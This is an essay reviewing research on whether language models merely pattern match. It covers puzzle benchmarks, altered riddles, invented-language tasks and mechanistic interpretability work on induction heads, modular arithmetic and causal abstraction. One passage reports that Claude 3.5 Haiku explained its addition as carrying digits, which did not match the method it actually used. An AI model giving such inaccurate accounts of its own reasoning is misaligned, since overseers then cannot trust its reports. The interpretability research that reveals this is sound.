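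### A river that nobody could cross

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerned another of the four puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original experiment included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. These cases have no solution, but the researchers marked models wrong for not solving them. They have since dropped those cases but maintain that the conclusion stands because the models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They suggest that examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs are rare on the web.

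That claim about memorised examples is fairly specific, and results from another model count against applying it to reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. It had little difficulty with two-person boats, and with a four-person boat it reliably got 100 pairs across, a solution it is very unlikely to have memorised.

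But the larger puzzle is easier than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can row over and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this never separates anyone from their agent, and it gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. A model only needs to find this short cycle and keep count. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there is no such cycle and most moves lead to a dead end. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires, so a graph of accuracy against the number of moves can't show by itself whether a model plans.

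### Riddles without the trick

A shortcut is easier to detect when it leads to a particular wrong answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so an answer about the horse's name would suggest the shortcut.

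Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each. Without the trick, people did better and the models did worse.

| | Riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as a trick question. If the questions had merely been confusing, we would expect a wider variety of mistakes.

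Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which lacked the trick. This is good evidence for a narrow kind of pattern matching, in which the model recognises a riddle and retrieves its answer. But memorising a riddle does not always lead a model to get the altered version wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and only Claude usually got the altered versions wrong.

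There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison between models and people. First, each person saw three riddles and three altered riddles in random order, so they could notice that some questions were straightforward, while the models saw each question on its own. Second, asking "How is that possible?" about something ordinary suggests a trick, and a reader with nothing else to go on might reasonably look for one. Fascendini and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that, even if guessing that there is a trick is rational, the models still fail to check whether the question calls for one.

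The models also answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt limited them to one definitive answer and a single sentence of explanation. A reasoning model that wrote "Friday, Saturday, Sunday, Monday" before answering might do much better, as people do when they stop to check. Until someone tests this, the experiment is evidence of how these models respond by default rather than of what they can work out.

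### Nonsense words and invented languages

In the experiments so far, models could fall back on a familiar answer. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried to prevent this by replacing the content words of new texts with random nonsense, while keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". One text was a paragraph about an American football player that ESPN had published the same day, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. Its translation of the nonsense version included 88 receptions for 884 yards and the offer of a one-year deal worth $12 million, but it named the wrong teams and turned seven years of mediocrity into years of steady growth.

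In a second text, someone asked whether it was safe to eat a kind of Dutch bacon raw. OpenAI's o3 translated this as a question about the safety of MSG, a flavour enhancer, in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef, and nearly everything else in it was close to the original. So the model combined a clue about the place with the structure of the whole passage.

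An n-gram model could not do this, because it would have no counts for word sequences that include "dwoiseed". A model that only retrieved stored passages could not do it either, since the originals were new. But a model that recognised the subject from the numbers and the sentence structure could guess much of the passage by writing a typical paragraph about a football contract. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call their cases illustrative and promise full results later. They also measured how similar 150 other translations were in meaning to the originals, but to interpret those scores we would need to know how well a typical paragraph on the same subject would score.

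Zimmerman and colleagues' tasks are stricter because the most natural continuation is wrong. They gave written rules without examples to GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, running each 50 times per rule. One set of tasks used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt showed the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's median output, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the ordinary story and 57% in the new language. If the model had just repeated the letters it had read, the two figures would have been similar. Llama, the only base model in the group, did not reliably distinguish between the two prompts.

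Another task was translating between two invented languages. In the first language, the ending -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copies -qw therefore puts a past event in the future. With about 15 rules to follow at once, all the models came closer to the right translation than random strings did.

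The hardest version required an answer that shared no characters with the prompt and consisted mostly of digits and punctuation. On a scale where 1 means the answer contains the same short character sequences as the correct answer, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning occasionally got the whole answer right.

Contamination seems an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They could not search the training data of GPT-4o or Qwen, which is not public, but that data is unlikely to contain a long answer in a language the researchers had just invented.

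The results count strongly against the thesis that surface patterns are enough to explain what models do. The models applied 15 unfamiliar rules that they were given in the prompt. ELIZA could copy nonsense words into its templates, but its programmer had written those templates in advance. A defender of the thesis could reply that models have learned to substitute symbols according to a table in the prompt. Calling that "pattern matching" makes the term include much of what we normally call following instructions.

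The paper is a preliminary report on part of a larger set of tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues say that a correct output does not reveal how the model produced it, and that a wrong output may come from a model that represented the rule but could not produce the right form. The latter is quite plausible for the answers in digits and punctuation, since performance fell most when the models had to use familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways.

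### From orbits to gravity

A model might also perform well on one task without having learned anything that helps with a closely related one. Astronomy has a well-known precedent. Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shape and timing of their orbits, but he did not have the law of gravity. Newton's law, by which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r² (where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant), accounts for orbits as well as tides and falling apples.

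In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict a planet's next positions, then trained it a little further to give the force on the planet. If the model had been using the force to predict the positions, it should have learned this second task quickly and applied it to new solar systems. Its force predictions were poor. The formulas the researchers fitted to those predictions differed from Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems.

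The failure is striking because the predicted positions already contain most of what the model needed. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at three moments separated by a short time Δt, its acceleration is approximately

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt².

Force is mass times acceleration, so anyone who knew the planet's mass could calculate the force from the model's own predictions. The model evidently did not use this relationship when the researchers had it predict forces.

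Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned shortcuts suited to predicting orbits. We should be a little more cautious, because further training tests performance by showing which new task the model learns easily, and a model could contain useful information that a short period of training doesn't bring out. The experiment is more decisive against the argument, sometimes made by enthusiasts, that a system that predicts the world accurately must have learned the laws behind it. This model predicted orbits well but did not carry a law of gravity over to the new task.

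The model was also trained only on orbits. A large language model has been trained on text about Newton and can state his law, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would use the law. Testing that would require a task on which the law and the available shortcuts give different answers.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are meant to make memorised answers useless. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot beside it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not publish the puzzles behind its official scores.

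According to the foundation, o3 solved 3.0% of the private puzzles in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved 92.5% in July 2026. The later score makes it hard to defend the conclusion that language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems, which many people could have drawn from o3's score in 2025. It also rules out the claim that models succeed only by recalling the answers to test questions, unless the puzzles leaked.

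Developers may have found a way to train models to discover rules in general, or they may have trained them on very large numbers of similar puzzles, until most of the rules in the test were combinations of rules that the models had practised. Either or both would raise the score, so the score alone does not show what changed. Keeping the test puzzles private protects against only the simplest kind of contamination. Without access to the training data, nobody outside the company can say how much of the test it covered. A useful next test would use grids with a type of rule that no practice puzzle had used, but only someone who knew what the models had practised could design it.

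### Two programs with the same moves

A model's behaviour can rule out a procedure whenever someone has described the procedure well enough to say where it would fail. If a model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, it could not be using a stored list of moves for each size, because it would need infinitely many lists. Similarly, counts of letter sequences cannot produce a correct translation into a script that the prompt has only just defined.

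A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi could be using at least two methods. One is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, which involves solving a smaller version of the same puzzle, and within it a smaller one again. The other is to alternate between two kinds of move. On odd-numbered moves, you move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, you make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Both methods produce the same list of moves for every stack, so we can't tell from correct solutions alone which one the model used.

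A model's mistakes can help show which method it is using. Qwen3-4B wrongly moved disk 5 at move 23, but the odd-and-even rule requires moving the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. One mistake doesn't rule out that the model was using the rule, because it might have followed the rule most of the time and then miscounted the moves.

Starting with the disks scattered over the three pegs would be a better test, because the method of solving smaller puzzles still works from there, while the odd-and-even rule may never reach the goal. A model that succeeded from every starting position could not be relying on that rule alone, but it could be using a third method that gives the same answers as the first, even when the disks start scattered.

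For any finite set of tests, different procedures can give the same answers, and some will give the same answers to every possible question. The two methods for solving an ordinary Tower of Hanoi stack differ in what a model must keep track of. If it breaks the puzzle into smaller puzzles, it has to store which one it is working on and what to do after finishing it. The odd-and-even rule requires only the positions of the disks and which disk's turn it is to move.

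## What has been found inside the models

To learn what a model keeps track of, researchers have to study its weights and activations. They best understand how models do tasks much simpler than the Tower of Hanoi, such as repeating a sequence or adding two numbers. Some of the mechanisms they have found are pattern matching in a narrow sense, while others count as pattern matching only if the term covers any regularity at all.

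### Copying what came next

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how transformers continue a sequence of the form "A B … A" with "B". Given "lamp seven fog blue lamp", for example, a model makes "seven" more probable. This works even when the words are random, so the model can't be relying on how often "seven" follows "lamp" in its training text.

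Two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each word into the position after it, so the activations at "seven" record that the previous word was "lamp". The head in the later layer, called an induction head, starts from the final "lamp" and gives most weight to any position that had "lamp" before it. That position holds "seven", so the head raises the probability that "seven" comes next. The later head depends on information from the earlier one, which fits the finding that induction heads appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

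This is pattern matching in a narrow and fully specified sense, and we can say where it should fail. If "lamp" has not occurred before, there is nothing to copy. If "seven" followed it once and "green" followed it another time, the simple rule doesn't determine which to choose. But unlike an n-gram table, the procedure works on pairs of words that never occurred together in training. It applies to whatever we substitute for A and B, as Gary Marcus requires of the algebraic rules he contrasts with pattern matching. So even copying has features of both.

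Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning improved sharply early on, just when induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlations, as they acknowledged. They also needed a looser version of the mechanism, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the current ones. Unless someone specifies what counts as resemblance, this version is somewhat empty, like "similarity" in Skinner's account of speech.

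Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences when their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had some other method as well. Switching off equal numbers of other heads made little difference in any of the models.

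*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines why training produces these heads. It proves that training a simplified two-layer transformer changes the weights only within a 19-dimensional space. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

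### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 80 and 50, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

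Swapping interchangeable fragments could not have produced it. Replacing 80 with any other number in the range changes the answer, whatever the second number is. The same is true of every other number, so no two numbers are functionally equivalent and the coverage contains only the training examples.

The network had instead learned to treat numbers as angles. One of its settings turns a number n into n × 14/113 of a full turn. For 80 this gives nine full turns and 328.1 degrees, and for 50 it gives six full turns and 70.1 degrees. Adding the two angles and dropping a full turn leaves 38.2 degrees, which is also the angle for 17 after dropping its two full turns. Numbers 113 apart have the same angle, just as times 12 hours apart look the same on a clock, so the network doesn't need a separate step to divide by 113.

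The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry. If α is the angle for the first number and β the angle for the second, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For this sum, that is 0.849 × 0.341 − (−0.528) × 0.940, or 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine, 0.619. Then, for every possible answer c with angle γ, the network computes

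cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ.

This score is highest, at 1, when γ is the same angle as α + β, as it is for 17. But 25 scores almost as high, because its angle is only 1/113 of a turn from 17's. The network therefore does the same calculation at five different speeds around the circle and adds up the scores. With the five speeds weighted equally, as they roughly are in the network, the total scores are as follows.

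| Turns per 113 steps | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found these five speeds, or frequencies, in the network's weights. To test the explanation, they removed the five frequencies, and the network could then only guess. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. The error on unseen pairs also fell when they replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosines.

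They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually developed the trigonometric method while still holding the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after training, which penalised large weights, had removed those answers. Saying that the network "matched patterns" would have been equally true throughout, although "it memorised the answers" was true only early on. The pattern-matching description also would not have led anyone to look for cosines.

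*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks that multiply and take the remainder turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. When dividing by 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. Since 2 is the remainder of 3² and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴, we can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves the remainder 1, as 8 does. Described by these exponents, the networks use only a few frequencies, as in addition. Earlier studies found that they used every frequency, which suggested that the method was different and hard to interpret. According to the paper, those studies got this result because they analysed the networks in terms suited to addition.

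These networks are tiny and are trained on a single task. Even for modular addition, some training settings lead to a different mechanism, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work. So we can't assume that a language model, which has learned arithmetic from ordinary text, uses five cosines to do it.

### Subtraction by partial rules

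In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. Their running example was "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. In Llama3-8B's input, each whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, without the separate digits that a child would line up in columns.

Researchers patched parts of the model and found a circuit that accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic prompts. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and layers of neurons in the second half of the model then make the right answer more probable. Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, matter much. Many of them follow rules that a person can recognise. One neuron, for example, is highly active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range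 more probable. Others respond to other conditions on the numbers, such as the first number being even.

Several rules together can narrow down the answer, though no single rule gives it. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results that end in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that favours results in the 150s would leave only 158. Each rule adds a little to the probability of every number that fits it, and the right answer ends up the most probable because it fits most of the rules.

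Nikankin and colleagues used a program to compare the activity of the important neurons with a list of such rules, and it matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. To check that the model used the rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules still supported the right answer, so we should not expect accuracy to collapse completely. They also switched off neurons from several rules that applied to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

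Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied, on average, to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, which suggests that its errors did not generally come from a lack of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, either because some did not respond when they should have or because they favoured the right number only weakly. In snapshots from the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules already explained most of its success at the first stage where it was good at arithmetic, so they did not replace an earlier method the way trigonometry replaced memorised answers in the small network.

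The researchers conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of individual sums. This is perhaps the mechanism in this area closest to what critics mean by "pattern matching". But that phrase doesn't specify that the patterns concern ranges and remainders, or imply that a wrong answer should usually satisfy most of the heuristics.

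The distinction between a bag of rules and an algorithm is also less sharp than it sounds. A result that lies in the 150s and ends in 8 must be 158, so a model whose rules always supplied the correct range of ten numbers and the correct last digit would have a correct method of subtraction. Llama3-8B falls short only because its rules are unreliable. Some of the rules may also be parts of a neater procedure. Lindsey and colleagues mention later work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found a version of the clock method in language models, while Nikankin and colleagues regard features of that kind as only part of the mechanism. They also warn that their categories are ones people find easy to recognise, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might subtract differently.

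### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found something between an algorithm and a bag of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied a simplified stand-in for the model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. The stand-in replaces neurons with features, each of which is active for a narrower and more recognisable range of inputs than a typical neuron.

For the prompt "36+59=", researchers found two parallel routes inside the model. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the model answers "95".

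The model finds the last digit with a lookup table, much as most adults know that 6 and 9 make 15 without counting. But it has no step that carries the 1. Even so, when the researchers asked it how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from their texts, separately from the method it uses. Its written explanation is therefore not evidence that it does column addition.

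The same lookup feature is active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of academic references, it is active when the model is about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The feature also helps predict when an astronomical observation will end from its start time and usual length. This reuse is an example of the shared operations that Chang and colleagues listed as a way to succeed without swapping fragments.

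A model can also use a result as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer "9", but when other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the model multiplies the 9 by 3 and answers "27". So a model can use a memorised table as part of a longer calculation, which a description of the table alone would leave out.

### Dallas again, and a rabbit

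The model answers the Dallas prompt with a similar mixture of a two-step route and a shortcut. The interventions also show that the parts of the two-step route have separate functions. Suppressing the features for "Dallas" hardly affected the ones that favour the names of capitals, and suppressing the features for "capital" hardly affected those for "Texas". A single association between the whole phrase and "Austin" would not alone explain these separate effects.

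The researchers also replaced Texas with places that are not American states. The answer still changed to match, but they had to make the replacement features stronger, which suggests that these places fit less naturally into a step that normally handles states. This slightly complicates the account, but it helps distinguish "finds the state, then finds its capital" from the less specific "finds a region, then finds its capital".

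Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a next-token predictor can look ahead. They gave the model a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may often rhyme without planning, or their tools may have missed the plan.

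### How far the tools reach

All the Claude examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues call these examples existence proofs. They warn that they chose the successful cases, and that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

The failures are also systematic. The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word instead of another, and it could easily miss a mechanism that works mainly through attention, as induction heads do. Even in one successful case, where the model supplied the opposite of "small" in French, the graph did not show a crucial step that changed where attention heads attended. Newer studies have the same limitation, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also holds attention fixed and keeps only the 7,500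 most influential features for each prompt.

Researchers are trying to make this work faster and to extend it to reasoning models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* automates the slow job of labelling and grouping features, but only for one model and a limited set of tasks. Its grouping does not account for where in the model a feature occurs or which other features influence it.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with its base model to examine why the reasoning model writes "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. The strongest influences were features, added by the reasoning training, that promote words of this kind. Those features drew mostly on representations the base model already had, not on other new features. The same was true when the model wrote "Wait" after apparent confusion over a typing error. So in this case the reasoning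 training attached a new response to existing representations, a smaller change than "the model learned to doubt itself" suggests. These results don't establish whether the text after "Wait" affects the final answer, so we can't conclude from them that the reconsidering is only for show.

### Stew on the table

The study most directly relevant to the phrase "pattern matching" is *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday causes and effects. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. There were 433 questions in 11 categories, each with two possible answers. In some, the reader had to identify the effect,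 and in others the cause.

The researchers use "pattern matching" narrowly, to mean that a response depends on the whole content of a problem, including details irrelevant to the answer. They contrast it with an abstract world model, which would treat "north of" the same way whether the thing to the north is a city or a painting. It could have turned out that neither people nor models match patterns in this sense, since irrelevant details might have made no difference to their responses.

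People answered 71% of the questions correctly overall, but their accuracy could change greatly with the object involved. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Models made similar mistakes. Gemma-4-12b, the open Google model that matched people best, answered 61% correctly overall, and its performance across the categories had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was looser for individual questions, with a correlation of 0.40 in a further set where only the object changed.

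When a second group was retested later in the session on the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their errors and could give reasons for them, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. But a repeated error may come from how someone interprets the question rather than from faulty reasoning. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali intends to heat the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. That reader has answered a slightly different question, and would answer it the same way the second time.

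People did better with distant things than with nearby ones, both on compass questions (64% against 58%) and on questions about what is in front of or behind Ali (75% against 67%). Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people seldom think in compass directions, whereas Chicago brings to mind a map. That explains the difference on the compass questions, but not on the questions about front and behind. Perhaps distant things are simply easier.

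### Which parts make a model resemble people

Similar errors don't show that people and models work in the same way. We can't run patching experiments on people, but Studdiford and Lupyan ran them on the attention heads of the open models, which they sometimes call neurons. For each question, they wrote three versions with a different relation, such as "south of" for "north of", which changed the right answer, and three with different content, such as a mountain for a painting, which kept the right answer the same. They then copied each head's activity from one version into another and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. They counted a head as content-sensitive if changing the content made more difference, and as structure-sensitive if changing the relation did.

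Gemma-4-12b had heads of both kinds, so it represented the abstract relations. But the content-sensitive heads were better at predicting which questions people would get right. A small advantage remained after the researchers controlled for question category, word frequency and how predictable the text was to GPT-2. Switching off content-sensitive heads also quickly reduced the model's resemblance to people, whereas switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The researchers found the same pattern across the 15 models they examined this way, and again with the questions where only the object changed.

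This is much better evidence than similar errors alone, because it connects the errors to particular parts of the model. But some of it has a simpler explanation. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off disturbs everything that later layers compute from them, and it also made the model less accurate. A badly damaged model will probably resemble people less, whatever the damaged parts did. The researchers compared the effect with removing random heads, but they did not choose those heads from the same layers. Doing so would be a straightforward way to check.

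The study supports the claim that these models rely heavily on content when they answer everyday questions, and that this partly explains why they make the same mistakes as people. It gives weaker support to the paper's claim of shared mechanisms, because the evidence about people is still behavioural. As Studdiford and Lupyan point out, a person who misjudges the painting can also stop, think again and notice the mistake. They allow that people and models may have abstract world models, but deny that either relies on them much to answer questions like these.

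The most accurate models don't fit this account as well. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, both well above the human average. Their successes and failures matched people's less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Some resemblance remained, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for the questions that people found hard. The researchers used these models through interfaces that returned only their output, so they could not examine the models' attention heads. They say they can't draw strong conclusions about these models, but they think the simplest explanation is that further training taught the models to adapt their abstractions to the task, rather than making their representations more abstract.

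That may be right, but the experiments don't favour it over the alternative that the better models make more use of abstract relations. If resembling people is a sign of content-sensitive processing, then resembling them less is, if anything, a reason to suspect some other kind of processing. Applying the same patching method to a model that correctly answers that the stew gets colder could help decide between the two explanations. If the model relies on where the stew is, copying activity from the question about coffee should not change its answer, but copying activity from a version with the stew on the stove should change it to "warmer".

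## How a mechanistic account can also be empty

Most of the interventions so far compare a network with a simpler procedure, such as finding the state and then its capital. Researchers change part of the network and check whether the output changes as it would if they had changed the matching step of the procedure. The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison exact. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. But researchers have to choose which activations match which step, and if they can match them however they like, they can make almost any algorithm fit.

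### Swapping part of a sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then add the third. To test this hypothesis, we run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. In the hypothesized algorithm, the first partial sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing the 3 with the 9 changes the base result to 9 + 3 = 12. We then do the same to the network with an interchange intervention, copying the activations that we think stand for the partial sum from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, while an output of 6 suggests that the network doesn't use those activations for the sum.

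One swap doesn't establish what the activations represent, because the answer would also be 12 if they represented the sum of the last two numbers, or of the first and third. Repeating the swap with a different source input distinguishes these possibilities.

| What the copied activations stand for | Output with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with source 4 + 1 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First + second number | 12 | 8 |
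| Second + third number | 12 | 11 |
| First + third number | 12 | 15 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. An accuracy of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap.

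Tests on real networks seldom give such a clear result. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the test to GPT-2 small as it added three numbers from 1 to 10. From layer 5 to layer 11, all three partial-sum algorithms had intermediate accuracy, which suggests that the model doesn't finish one partial sum before it starts on the rest.

### Finding the right coordinates

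The simplest way to match a network with an algorithm is to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own neurons. This fails when the network spreads several variables over the same neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two neurons store the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so they hold 0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.94 and −0.34 for (1, 0).

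Suppose we want to replace the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 0). The result should be (1, 1), so the output should be 1. If we copy the first neuron's value, both neurons hold 0.94, which no possible input produces, and the output is 0. But if we first turn the coordinates back by 20 degrees, replace the first one, and then restore the tilt, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, as they would for (1, 1), and the output is 1.

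The rotation in this example is an alignment map. In general, an alignment map φ converts a layer's activations h into the same number of new coordinates, φ(h), and researchers assign some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To swap a variable, they replace its coordinates with those from the source run. They then apply the inverse map φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations the network can use, so φ must be reversible.

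Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance, so researchers usually train one. They choose an algorithm, fix the number of coordinates for each of its variables, and adjust the map, leaving the network's weights unchanged, until swaps make the network give the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure accuracy on pairs of inputs they didn't use to train the map.

Most of this work allows only linear maps, such as rotations. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, so that a variable corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of possible activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, which raises the question of what happens with more complicated maps.

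### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions and with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps of values that could arise from real inputs.

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
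2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these are reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if its activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

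The sum 1 + 2 + 3 illustrates the proof. Different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify from them which sum the network is working on. The proof uses a map that stores the identity of the whole sum in every coordinate, and it assigns one of these coordinates to the first partial sum. That coordinate then contains a number that stands for "1 + 2 + 3", from which anyone could work out that the partial sum is 3.

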